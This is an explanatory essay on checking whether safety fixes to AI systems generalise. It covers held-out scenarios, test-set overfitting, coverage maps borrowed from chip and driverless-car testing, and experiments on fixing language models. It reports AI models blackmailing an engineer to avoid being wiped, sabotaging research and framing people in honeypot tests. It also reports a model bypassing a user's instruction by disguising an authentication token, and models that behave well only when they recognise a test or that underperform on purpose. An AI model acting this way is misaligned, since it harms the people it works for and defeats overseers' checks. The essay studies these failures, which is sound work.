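The training scores are identical, so we can't tell from them how the agents would do elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues then retested agents in their training mazes with sticky actions (the game sometimes repeats the agent's last action), random starting positions or both. Agents that did badly in new mazes still scored highly in these tests, and changing how often the game repeated an action didn't help expose them. Scores barely differed between agents trained on 10 mazes and those trained on 10,000.

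Adding the same randomness during training did little to prevent overfitting. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave each object in the training mazes a 50% chance of having its reward turned into a penalty, or its penalty into a reward. Nothing an agent learned in these mazes could help it in a new one, so a high score had to come from memory. Agents trained on ten of these mazes still scored 2.1. Random starts and a 25% chance of a repeated action improved scores in new mazes a little, but agents could still learn the mazes with randomly flipped rewards almost perfectly.

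Randomness does expose a cruder form of memorisation. An algorithm called Brute, which searches for a good sequence of moves without looking at the screen, once beat the best learning method on 45 of 55 Atari games. Sticky actions, which randomly repeat the previous move, disrupt that sequence. A neural network responds to its current position, so a small disturbance may not throw it off in a maze it has learned. A language model similarly responds to its input, so a fix tied to a surface feature could pass many slightly different replays.

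Other experiments also found large gaps. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) reports that agents trained on a single level of the game Zelda came close to the maximum score there, but often did worse on new levels than an agent choosing moves at random. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a sizeable gap remained even after agents had trained on 20,000 random mazes. Ten thousand closed the gap in Zhang and colleagues' simplest mazes, so no fixed number of training scenarios is enough for every task.

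These agents were small networks that knew nothing beyond their mazes. Language models start with much broader knowledge, which may help a fix carry over to new situations. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that most tests of language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning use settings similar to the training ones, so they reveal little about this. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) tested such agents in unfamiliar domains and found that similarity in realism or wording was not the main thing that helped. Training on Sokoban, a simple box-pushing puzzle, prepared agents better for a simulated science laboratory than training in a more realistic household simulation did. The paper also recommends lightly randomising the environment during training. This may help a fix generalise better, but developers still need unseen scenarios to check whether it does.

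### How a held-out set wears out

Held-out scenarios give a fair estimate of how well a fix works if the developers chose the fix without using them. If the developers test several fixes on the same scenarios and keep the best, those scenarios become part of the development process. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) calls this *test set overfitting* to distinguish it from the gap between training and test performance.

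Picking the best-scoring fix from many candidates can make it look much better than it is. Suppose developers test 150 fixes that are all equally good, and the errors in their scores are independent and roughly normal. The best score will be about 2.6 standard errors too high on average. With 200 held-out scenarios and a true failure rate of 19%, one standard error is about 2.8 percentage points, so the winning fix would appear to fail only about 12% of the time. On fresh scenarios, its expected failure rate would be 19%. Rerunning an unchanged model 150 times and keeping the best score would produce the same error.

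The error can grow faster if developers use earlier scores to design later fixes. Blum and Hardt (2015) demonstrated this in *The Ladder* with an attack on the leaderboards of Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions. In their experiment, a contestant guesses 12,000 random yes-or-no labels, 4,000 of which determine the public score. The contestant submits many random entries, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote on each label. The vote adds up the kept entries' small advantages over chance on the public labels. With 400 random entries, the combined entry would score about 57% on those labels, while the luckiest single entry would score about 52%. On the other 8,000 labels, the combined entry would still be right only half the time.

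Ordinary analysis can have the same effect by accident. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training cases, 10,000 held-out cases and 10,000 variables, none of them related to the labels. As a seemingly sensible precaution, the analyst kept only variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the held-out set, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

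As a remedy, Dwork and colleagues proposed a *reusable holdout* called Thresholdout, which limits what the analyst learns from the held-out data. For each question, it compares the results on the training set and the held-out set. If the two are close, it returns the training result, so the analyst learns only that they agree. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the held-out result with noise added. Each disagreement uses up part of a fixed budget, and Thresholdout stops answering when the budget runs out. It prevented the overfitting in the simulation.

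Using the constants in the main theorem, the formal guarantee requires about 1.4 million held-out cases for 100 questions, a tolerance of ten percentage points, 95% confidence and a budget of one disagreement. Dwork and colleagues did not mean these constants for direct use, and their simulation worked with 10,000 cases and looser settings. Even so, a team with a few dozen incidents could not rely on the theorem.

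The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's own method, is simpler. It releases a new score only when an entry beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score, so contestants can't exploit small fluctuations. Blum and Hardt proved that, for *k* submissions and *n* test cases, the error in the best score is at most on the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3). With ordinary scores, their attack can produce an error on the order of √(*k*/*n*), which grows much faster as submissions accumulate.

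### Why image benchmarks survived reuse

Blum and Hardt also ran the Ladder on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest about photo quality. It produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own system because the contestants had hardly overfitted. This was surprising at the time, since *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) had cited Kaggle contests as clear evidence that reuse leads to overfitting. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) recounts that Roelofs and colleagues examined about a hundred contests in 2019 and found little sign of it.

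Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, looked for the same damage in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images that researchers had used to compare models for almost a decade. They built new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as they could, including the image sources and labelling instructions. Models' accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet one. These drops might look like the result of years of tuning on the old tests.

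Later models' lead over earlier models grew on the new images, which pointed to another cause, because the lead should have shrunk if tuning had fitted the later models to the old images. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test, and the models ranked in almost the same order. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they built a test from only the easiest of their new images, accuracy returned almost exactly to its original level.

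This result shows that even a careful attempt to collect new cases of the same kind can produce a noticeably harder set. A fixed system might therefore fail more often on held-out scenarios because they are harder, even if the fix did not overfit. Running the unfixed system on the same scenarios would help to separate the two explanations.

### Why a small set of incidents may differ

The benchmarks had several protections against overfitting that a file of incidents usually lacks. One was their size, since *Rip van Winkle's Razor* notes that machine-learning test sets typically contain at least ten thousand cases. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) suggests that having many possible answers also helped. ImageNet has a thousand classes, whereas a safety test often has only two outcomes, pass and fail.

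Similarity between models may also have helped, as *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) argues. When models make mostly the same mistakes, their scores differ less by chance, so the luckiest one gains less of an advantage. In the example with 150 fixes, a correlation of 0.75 between their scores would halve the error from picking the best. Successive versions of one safety fix may well be this similar, but a retrained model and a new monitor probably would not be.

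The most important difference may be how much developers can see. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had agents based on Claude develop machine-learning models for eight tasks. Agents that learned only whether each attempt had improved on the best so far did at least as well as those that saw full scores. Most of the successful strategies were simple enough for another agent to reproduce from a 32-token description, roughly a sentence. But when the agents could inspect the validation data (the cases used to compare attempts) and were told to maximise the score at all costs, they overfitted badly. At 38 of 102 points where the score improved, it was more than 10% better on the validation data than on data the agents had never used. Those gains disappeared when a fresh agent had to work from the short description.

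Developers who study an incident transcript line by line have at least as much access as those agents, though they usually don't want to cheat. They could try a similar check by describing the fix in a sentence, without the details of the incident, and asking someone else to build it from that description. If the rebuilt fix fails the replay, the original may have depended on those details.

Limiting feedback gives little protection when the test set is small. For 5,000 validation cases and up to 50 attempts, Bertran and colleagues calculate that the score is within 2.4 percentage points of its true value at the first improvement and within 4.7 at the seventh, with 95% confidence overall. For 50 cases, their formula gives margins of 24 and 47 points.

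A reused test can also estimate overall progress well while often being wrong about individual changes. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, had a language model propose changes to a program that predicts forest types. In each of 200 rounds, a simple rule accepted the change with the largest gain on the same 2,000 test cases, if any change helped. Over 30 runs it accepted about 390 changes, of which 75 brought no real improvement. The final programs were still 7.04 points better than the original on fresh data, and the reused test overstated that gain by only 0.43 points. That error hardly matters for tracking progress on a benchmark, but developers deciding whether to trust a particular safety fix have more reason to worry about the 75 changes that brought no real improvement.

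Sun and colleagues avoided these mistakes with a method that reveals only which change, if any, it accepts, and requires stronger evidence as the rounds go on. It accepted no false improvements in the same 30 runs and ended with almost the same gain, 7.02 points. But with few scenarios, the standard is very hard to meet. Suppose developers have 50 held-out scenarios, propose one fix per round, and allow a 5% chance of any false acceptance. If the old and new systems differ in ten scenarios in the first round, the new one must do better in all ten. By round 20, after three accepted fixes, a new system would need to do better in at least 29 scenarios and worse in none.

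A team can instead keep replacing its held-out scenarios. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and demoting each one to a validation set after a round of use. For safety fixes, this would mean moving held-out scenarios to the development cases once their results have influenced a fix, then drawing new ones from the same bucket for the next test.

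## How to build held-out scenarios of the same kind

Developers can generate new scenarios from a failure bucket only if they have defined the bucket well enough. Engineers who test computer chips have the same problem on a larger scale, because a chip accepts far more combinations of inputs than anyone could try. They use *coverage-driven verification*, which divides the possible tests into buckets, fills each bucket with random examples and counts the results. Yoav Hollander, who criticised OpenAI's replay, helped invent the method. It became standard for chips, and developers of driverless cars now rely on it heavily, according to Foretellix's *When is misalignment just a bug?* (2026).

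### From chips to driverless cars

Foretellix's *Verification, coverage and maximization* explains the method with a small arithmetic unit that adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two 32-bit numbers. Its 66 bits of input allow about 74 billion billion different tests, of which the engineers can run a million. If they choose the numbers uniformly at random, the chance that even one test includes a zero is only about 1 in 2,100, although zero is an obvious place for an arithmetic fault. Hollander thinks copying the numbers people typically enter would be just as poor a way to find bugs.

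The engineers instead list the kinds of input that might behave differently, such as zero, the largest possible number and small negative numbers, and give each kind, or bucket, a share of the tests. They pick a new random value from the bucket for each test, so the tests of small negative numbers don't all use −3. If they know the unit uses a shortcut to multiply numbers below 64, they add tests at 63, 64 and 65. If they suspect two features interact, they *cross* them, making a bucket for every combination. For example, crossing a controller's five states with a memory buffer's two states, full and not full, gives ten buckets.

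A *coverage map* is a table of these buckets that records how often the engineers tested each one and how often the system failed there. The engineers can see from the empty buckets what they haven't tested, which they couldn't learn from a list of passed tests. A full map doesn't prove the system is safe, because it contains only the buckets that somebody thought of. When a bug reveals a missing bucket, the engineers add it, and the overall coverage score falls until they fill it.

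For a driverless car, the dimensions of the map might be the weather, the type of road and the behaviour of other road users. In the cars that Foretellix (2025) describes, AI does most of the perception, prediction, planning and control. Developers increasingly train these functions as one system, so engineers have no clearly separate parts to test. Engineers can instead use a coverage map to divide up the car's behaviour and decide which areas to test further, which to fix and which to keep the car out of.

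A language model has no separately testable parts. In Foretellix's *Coverage-Driven Alignment*, Hollander proposes using coverage maps for alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), both to generate training material and to test the result. He describes the proposal as "a methodology import argument, not a result".

### Turning one failure into a family

A team building a bucket from the speedrun incident would start with the Model Spec rule that the model broke. Under that rule, an explicit instruction from the person in charge outranks text found inside a task.

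Sometimes no requirement exists. Hollander calls this a *spec bug* and gives the example of an AI that runs a company and quietly agrees on prices with a competitor because nobody thought to forbid it. The developers then have to write the missing rule before the tests, since a judge needs a rule to score against.

The requirement says nothing about GitHub, Slack or benchmarks, so a bucket based on it can include tasks that look very different from the incident. The last three rows of this table are invented examples:

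| Task | Instruction from the person in charge | Conflicting line in the task's documents |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model in fewer steps (the incident) | Post results only to Slack | Submit results publicly on GitHub |
| Move records to a new database | Keep the old database | Delete the old database after the move |
| Find a venue for a conference | Collect quotes but pay nothing | Pay a deposit to hold the date |
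| Tidy up a mailing list | Don't email anyone | Send every subscriber a confirmation |

The team also needs tasks where the person in charge has set no restriction and the model should follow the documents. Without them, a model that had learned to distrust all documentation would appear fixed. Hollander recommends testing ordinary performance across the same map as the safety tests, which would reveal this kind of damage.

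To generate many such tasks, testers need to choose the dimensions along which the tasks differ. For this failure, Hollander's July post for Foretellix lists four *input dimensions*, which testers can set: the source of an instruction (the person in charge, the task's own documents or untrusted text that the model happens to read), the type of conflict, whether the action can be undone, and whether the conflict comes early, midway or late in the run. The post also lists two *output dimensions*, which testers can only observe: how the model got round the restriction (by exploiting a security flaw, splitting the action into innocent-looking steps or using a permitted route in an unintended way) and whether it said what it was doing.

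In each test, a program picks the inputs at random and records the outputs. A judge then decides whether the model obeyed the higher authority, told someone about the conflict or did neither.

With three sources of instructions, four types of conflict, two levels of reversibility and three positions in the run, there are 72 combinations, and every added dimension would multiply that number. Hollander would start by crossing only two dimensions at a time, or by going through the values of one, and let the others vary at random. A related shortcut, *all-pairs testing*, pairs every value of each dimension at least once with every value of every other dimension. This example has 53 such pairs, but each scenario covers six of them, and 12 well-chosen scenarios can cover them all. Testing a pair once would reveal only a failure that happens almost every time, so testers have to return to each bucket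 with different random details. If two dimensions interact strongly, testers can then try all the combinations of those two.

### Buckets that are too many or too narrow

Sampling can handle a huge number of combinations, but only if someone can list the dimensions. Hollander thinks this may be the hardest problem for his proposal. An AI that runs companies might manage restaurants or vending machines, each with its own strategies and ways to go wrong. He suggests a separate map for each kind of business, a map organised by types of harm, or a random sample of businesses, but he isn't sure any of these would be enough. The problem is milder when developers want to test a fix for one known failure, because the requirement the AI broke limits which dimensions matter.

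A greater danger for a single fix is that developers will define the bucket too narrowly. A team that knows the incident could define it as benchmark tasks that mention GitHub, set aside a hundred of them and report an excellent result on held-out scenarios. The scenarios would technically be held out, but the test would miss the same overfitting that a replay misses. The team can reduce this risk by writing down the definition before anyone builds the fix, and by asking someone who hasn't seen the fix to derive the definition from the requirement. Testing neighbouring buckets also helps. Hollander advises developers to find the extent of a problem by varying the details of the failed run and seeing which variants also fail, and then to write training material for that whole area "and even beyond".

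### Reserving scenarios, fixing and retesting

The team should set aside the held-out scenarios before starting on the fix and keep related scenarios together. If it has twenty rewordings of the database task, all twenty should go into either training or the test. Otherwise the model could train on nineteen versions and be tested on the twentieth.

For each bucket, Hollander would then write short stories in which an AI handles the situation well, and train the model on them. He borrows this approach from Anthropic, which found that teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour worked better than showing it examples. One commenter on his post thought this success made the map largely unnecessary. The commenter argued that if developers give a model good character, going through more situations should add little, just as nobody expects chief executives to become more ethical with experience.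 The commenter accepted that the map could still help a company check whether later training had damaged the model's character.

Hollander replied that the map is for finding out where the character training worked and where it failed unnoticed. He thinks such a model needs the map more than others do, because "be of good character" doesn't explicitly cover price-fixing or rules that change halfway through a project. This is a good argument for testing across the map, since developers can't know whether good character carries over to new situations without trying some. It is a weaker argument for writing training stories for every bucket. If character training works as intended, the model should also do well in buckets nobody wrote a story for, and developers could leave some out of training to check.

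After the fix, the team runs the old and new systems on the same reserved scenarios. The invented results below show how a map can reveal something that a single total would not. Suppose the developers believe the model forgot its instructions during long runs and have trained it to remember them better.

| Illustrative bucket | Held-out scenarios | Violations by old model | Violations by new model | New violations missed by monitor |
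|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early conflict, reversible action | 100 | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| Early conflict, irreversible action | 100 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Late conflict, reversible action | 100 | 22 | 5 | 1 |
| Late conflict, irreversible action | 300 | 66 | 12 | 2 |

The new model does much better when the conflict comes late, but early conflicts cause almost as many violations as before. A model is unlikely to have forgotten an instruction it has just read, so this pattern suggests that the training fixed the forgetting but not a second problem, a tendency to prioritize the task's documents over the user.

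Across all 600 scenarios, the violation rate falls from 17.5% to 5.3%. These overall rates are a misleading guide to real use because the testers deliberately took half of the scenarios from the bucket they were most worried about. Suppose that in real use nine conflicts out of ten come early, and that half of the actions are reversible whether the conflict comes early or late. If the buckets are weighted to match, the rate falls only from 9.9% to 7.2%. Developers can use scenarios chosen to find bugs to estimate the failure rate in real use only if they also know how often each bucket comes up in real use.

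The judge has to be independent of both the monitor and the model under test. In his August post for Foretellix, Hollander warns that two models with shared weights or a common ancestor may overlook the same things without any coordination. He recommends using a judge from a different model family and rewording the material before the judge sees it. He would also test the model with the monitor switched off, the monitor alone on recorded violations, and then both together. If developers tested only the combination, a good monitor could hide that the model had become worse.

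All this is expensive, particularly if developers can repair a model only by returning to an earlier version and repeating a long period of training. To save time, Hollander suggests testing between phases of training and first trying a fix in a form that is quick to make and easy to remove, such as a file of written instructions or a small set of extra weights. A fix that works as a written instruction may not work when developers train it into the model, so the final version needs its own test on scenarios that the trials did not use. He also doubts that companies will pay for such testing without outside pressure. Carmakers face investigations and liability after a crash, but he sees almost nothing comparable for AI developers, and he expects companies to favor faster releases over careful verification.

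### Varying a failure without losing its cause

Developers often don't know which features of an incident caused the failure. In *Scenic*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) used controlled variation to find out. Scenic is a programming language for describing scenes in which some details are fixed and others are random. A scene can specify a car at one exact position or just a car somewhere on a road. It can also fall between the two. A car near an exact position resembles a slightly randomised replay, and a badly parked car is closer to a failure bucket.

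Fremont and colleagues trained a neural network to find cars in 4,000 images from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. They picked one image of a single car, seen from behind at a slight angle, that the network had reported as three cars. Its precision on that image, the share of reported cars that were real, was 33.3%. They then generated sets of 150 images, keeping most of the scene the same in each set and varying the rest. Precision rose to 80.3% when they varied the model and colour of the car, but only to 50.5% when they varied the background. Further rounds suggested that the car's closeness to the camera and the viewing angle mattered, and that the model made little difference once the car was close.

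To repair the network, they replaced 400 of the 4,000 training images and trained it again. One version used cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the failed image, a common technique called *augmentation*. Two others used new scenes of cars close to the camera, one with cars at any angle and the other with cars only at a shallow angle. They tested each network on 400 general images like those in the original test, and also measured recall, the share of real cars that the network found.

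| Replacement for 10% of the training images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9% | 92.7% |
| Altered copies of the failed image | 78.7% | 92.1% |
| New scenes with a close car | 87.4% | 91.6% |
| New scenes with a close car at a shallow angle | 84.0% | 92.1% |

Training on copies of the one failure made the network worse overall, while training on the broader family of scenes improved its precision and slightly lowered its recall. The narrower family, the shallow-angle scenes, helped less. Fremont and colleagues suspect that the network overfitted to both the copies and the narrower family. The table gives no margins of error, and in another of their experiments with the same type of network, precision varied by roughly 2 to 6 points between training runs. The small gain from shallow-angle scenes could easily be chance, and even the larger differences would be more convincing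 with several runs each.

A variant can also fail for a reason unrelated to the original incident. In *Bug2Scenario*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated crash in which another road user got in the car's way. When they told a language model only that the car had crashed and asked for a similar scenario, it produced one in which the car ran a red light. Developers who treated this as the same kind of failure might conclude that their fix for the crash had failed, even though the new scenario didn't test it.

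Bug2Scenario tries to prevent this by first writing down the cause of the original failure, using the scenario file and the record of the run. The description names the road users involved, how they interacted, what went wrong and which conditions a variant must keep. A language model then suggests changes, such as to the weather, the routes or the other vehicles, and fixed rules turn these into files the simulator can run. After the run, software collects the evidence, and human reviewers compare the video and other records with the original cause. They classify the cause as strictly preserved, partly preserved or not preserved.

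Cao and colleagues started from 30 failures and had six language models each write one variant of every failure, for a total of 180. Of these variants, 94 led to some failure, but reviewers confirmed the original cause in only 65. The same models also wrote 180 variants from just a summary of the scenario and the type of failure, and 53 of those preserved the cause. The difference between 65 and 53 could be chance (p = 0.104). When Cao and colleagues included partly preserved causes, the totals were 99 and 80 (p = 0.011). Both tests treat the 180 pairs of variants as independent, but each original failure supplied six pairs, so even the second result is less certain than it looks.

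For a held-out test, developers should reuse Bug2Scenario's description of the cause but not its rule for keeping variants. Bug2Scenario keeps a variant only if the failure happens again. That rule suits a collection of regression tests, but regression to the mean would distort any failure rate estimated from the collection. Developers should instead decide whether a scenario belongs to the bucket from its conditions alone, before they know whether the system failed in it.

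### What spoils a held-out set

Near-copies of known failures are hard to exclude from a held-out set, because many methods of finding new failures start from old ones. In *DREAMTEST*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied programs that search for situations in which an AI agent will park a simulated car badly, let a humanoid robot fall over or drive off a track. Some of these programs start with recorded failures, change them step by step and can end up proposing the same failures again. Earlier studies counted these repeats as discoveries. Xu and colleagues count a failure as new only if its settings, rounded to four decimal places, differ from those of every failure on record.

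That rule excludes exact copies but would admit a scenario in which the car starts a millimetre further left. Xu and colleagues therefore also group the new failures by how the agent behaved and count how many groups each search found. Because no number of groups is obviously right, they repeat the count with every number from 2 to 40. Text scenarios have no coordinates to round, but developers could apply the same idea by comparing the features on their coverage map. Two tasks that have different project names but match on every dimension are probably near-copies.

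A search designed to find new failures can't measure how often a system fails. In the parking task, the agent failed in about 1.4% of ordinary situations. Xu and colleagues' best search proposed 50 situations at a time, and on average 14.5 of them, or 29%, produced new failures. To estimate a failure rate, developers need scenarios drawn at random from the bucket, and should report those results separately from the search results.

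Held-out scenarios can also resemble the training scenarios too closely if the same generator made both. If one language model writes every conflict between a user and a document, it may always put the offending line at the end of a file called README. A fix could then teach the model to distrust the last line of that file, and it would pass on any number of new scenarios from the same generator. Hollander wants a single coverage map to guide both training and testing, so that they keep covering the same kinds of situations. Developers can share the map and still have different people or models write the two sets. They can also keep one value of a dimension out of training, for example by saving all database tasks for the test.

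In the parking task, Xu and colleagues trained a model to predict which situations the agent would fail in, and scored it on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.82 on held-out situations of the same kind as its training data, but only 0.63 when the car had to reach parking spaces that had never been the goal in training. Developers who looked only at the first score would have overestimated how well the model could predict failures in an unfamiliar part of the same car park.

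Sometimes the held-out scenarios are the training scenarios under other names. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) report finding this in their own tests with MetaDrive, a driving simulator, in *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*. They had numbered the test scenarios from 10,000 upwards to keep them apart from the training scenarios, but the software wrapped those numbers round to the beginning of the list. Scenario 10,007 was therefore scenario 7, and the two runs matched bit for bit. Tetteh and Fleming could still compare the systems in the study, since all of them had the same advantage, but they could no longer treat the crash rates as results on unseen scenarios.

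By default, the simulator also created new traffic whenever a scenario restarted, so two runs of the same scenario differed at all 1,000 steps. That randomness would have hidden the duplication from anyone who only watched the runs. Tetteh and Fleming saw the match because they had fixed the traffic. Developers should likewise switch off the random parts and compare the contents of their training and test scenarios, rather than rely on file names or numbers.

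Tetteh and Fleming report two further defects that would affect a comparison between an old and a new system. Recorded runs from the FormulaOne racing task repeated exactly in all five attempts on the type of hardware that had produced them, but in none of seven attempts on other machines. In some runs of that task, more than 99% of the logged score was a bonus given only to help the system learn, so a developer could have learned almost nothing from the log about how well the system drove.

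### Old scenarios and new systems

A scenario can lose its value as a test even if it never leaks into training. In *Re-using Concrete Test Scenarios Generally Is a Bad Idea*, Hauer, Pretschner and Holzmüller (2020) use a counterexample from simulated driving to show that a scenario's quality as a test depends on the system being tested. A scenario that is difficult for one car may be easy for another that brakes earlier or takes a different line, so a faulty system can pass a catalogue of scenarios that were difficult for other systems. They conclude that engineers should generate test scenarios for each system they test.

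Xu and colleagues found that a record of failures can quickly go out of date. Their humanoid robot had kept learning after its early falls, so they put the finished robot back into 10,658 starting positions from its training. It now passed 439 of the roughly 750 it had originally failed, so someone replaying only the old failures would have seen well over half of them disappear. But the robot also fell in 406 positions where it had previously stayed upright, and its overall failure rate barely changed, from 7.0% to 6.6%.

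Developers can therefore keep the definition of a bucket for years while replacing the scenarios in it. To compare two versions, they should draw a fresh random sample and run both versions on it, since scenarios chosen to be hard for one version would make the other look better. They can search separately for the new version's weaknesses. The old scenarios can still serve as regression tests.

Adding scenarios to an existing collection is easier than replacing them, but it doesn't rule out overfitting. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, Maiorano (2026) followed a marketing assistant built from several language-model agents through 38 test runs in four weeks. The collection grew from 59 to 133 scenarios, partly because the developers turned failures into new tests, while the share of scenarios the assistant passed fell by a small but statistically significant amount. Maiorano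 argues that this is inconsistent with overfitting, because scores should have stayed level or risen if the scenarios had been designed to be passed.

The argument doesn't work, because harder new scenarios can lower the total even while the system overfits to the old ones. To separate the two effects, one can look at periods in which the collection stayed the same size. These are the first and last success rates that Maiorano reports for each size of the full collection:

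| Scenarios in the collection | First run | Last run |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 86 | 94.2% | 98.8% |
| 88 | 95.5% | 100.0% |
| 106 | 93.4% | 99.1% |
| 133 | 95.5% | 98.5% |

The score dropped after every expansion, then rose again while the developers worked with the same scenarios. This pattern could come from overfitting, real improvement or, with so few runs, luck. The scores on newly added scenarios would be the best evidence, since the developers could not yet have tuned the assistant to them. When the collection grew from 88 to 106, the assistant went from passing everything to failing seven scenarios. It passed only 61% of the 18 new scenarios if all seven failures were among them, but every new scenario if the failures were all on old ones. Recording the first result on each new scenario separately would have shown how many of the failures were on new scenarios, without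 extra runs.

### Models that recognise a test

The methods so far assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it would in the same situation outside one. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can break that assumption. A model that behaves well whenever it notices a test would do well on every held-out scenario, even if developers had carefully kept the scenarios out of training.

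Hollander thinks randomisation helps to some extent. Developers can vary the computer's configuration, the timing of messages and other details that might reveal a test, so that the model can't be sure when good behaviour is necessary. He expects this to become an arms race as models get better at reading their surroundings. Randomisation also doesn't help with a model that always deliberately performs below its ability, because such a model doesn't need to tell tests from real use. To detect that, he suggests running ability tests alongside the safety tests and looking for inconsistent results.

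He concedes that none of this would stop a sufficiently capable model that already had its own goals and worked out that a scenario was artificial. He compares this to the difference between safety and security. Engineers can estimate how often a car will have an accident, but such an estimate is of little use against an attacker who looks for one weakness and exploits it every time. In his view, coverage maps suit models that mostly behave well but sometimes slip. He would test such models repeatedly during long training, hoping to notice a change before a model became able to hide it.

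For now, models sometimes describe what they are doing as they break a rule, as OpenAI's model did when it disguised an authentication token. In his July post for Foretellix, Hollander suggests using these accounts to improve the map, for example by noting what the model saw as an obstacle and whether it considered asking the user. He warns against rewarding or punishing a model for these accounts in training. He would also track the share of violations that each new model commits without describing them, using comparable scenarios. If that share rose, developers would have some warning that they were losing this source of evidence.

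## Experiments on fixes to language models

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has compared two fixes for a failed test, one built from near-copies of the test and the other from quite different material. The test came from a 2025 study in which models from many developers sometimes did harmful things in fictional dilemmas. In its best-known scenario, a model handling a company's email learns that it will soon be wiped and that Kyle, the employee in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time, according to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's short account of how it tried to fix this.

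*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) uses the average result on three *honeypots*, which are tests that contain a tempting opportunity to misbehave. In one the model can blackmail someone, in another it can sabotage research, and in the third it can frame someone for a crime. Most of the experiments started from Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic finished the initial training of both models before it published the blackmail scenario, so their initial training data could not have included the published scenario.

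### Training close to the test

Kutasov and colleagues first tried training Sonnet 4 on examples of good behaviour in situations much like the tests. They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a competing AI's work. They then trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the assistant rejected the unethical option. The average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

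They then improved the responses by generating them with an added instruction to think carefully about the role of AI agents, work openly within society's rules and leave final decisions to people. They deleted this instruction before training, so the model saw only the resulting responses. The assistant refused the bait in both sets of examples, but its explanations differed. In one response written without the instruction, an assistant that assesses damaged boats declined to sabotage a rival system but discussed the matter mainly in terms of its own goals of keeping vessels safe and reducing downtime. In one written with the instruction, the assistant considered its duty not to falsify records and looked for a proper way to object. Training on the better responses cut the rate to about 3%. Nearly tripling the amount of training text, to 85 million tokens (the word fragments that models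 read), cut it to about 1%.

This fix almost eliminated the misbehaviour in the three tests, so rerunning only those tests would make the problem look nearly solved. Anthropic also had a broader automated audit, which covered many other kinds of misbehaviour and played no part in the training. Kutasov and colleagues report that training close to the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in this audit. They consider such a fix risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer. The high blackmail rate had warned Anthropic of a wider problem, and much of that problem remained after the training lowered the rate.

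### Advice instead of temptation

Kutasov and colleagues also tried training material in which the user, rather than the model, faces the temptation. The user has a reasonable goal and could reach it by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the model gives advice. In one example, a security engineer for a power grid asks how far to let automatic defences act without human approval. The model declines to pick a number, discusses an earlier automated response that cut power to 47,000 customers, and suggests ways to speed up the approvals instead.

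| Further training given to Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Refusals in scenarios like the tests | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Refusals with better reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More refusals with better reasoning | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

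Training on the advice conversations matched the best result on the tests with about 1/28 as much text. The resulting model also had the best overall score on an older version of the audit, ahead of the models trained on near-copies of the tests.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of making training material look different from the test. Claude had also rewritten each response in the advice data to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. Without this rewriting, training on advice left the misbehaviour rate at 19%, barely below where it started. The quality of the responses therefore mattered a great deal, and could also explain some of the advantage on the audit. A cleaner comparison would rewrite the responses to the near-copies in the same way, then audit both models.

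Kutasov and colleagues also used the three tests to compare many datasets, which helped them choose the advice fix. The audit result is therefore more convincing than the results on those tests.

Other training material unrelated to blackmail also helped. In separate experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. They also took ordinary training conversations containing harmful requests and added varied instructions and descriptions of software tools that were no use for the task. Honeypot scores then improved faster during training.

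These results fit their explanation of the original failure. Safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted mostly of chats without tools, so it gave them little guidance on how to act as agents. Kutasov and colleagues think the models treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what they had learned from fiction about AIs. They cite one test in which Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If this explanation is right, teaching the model only how to handle the Kyle scenario would leave the same gap in its training for other situations.

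### Released models and narrow problems

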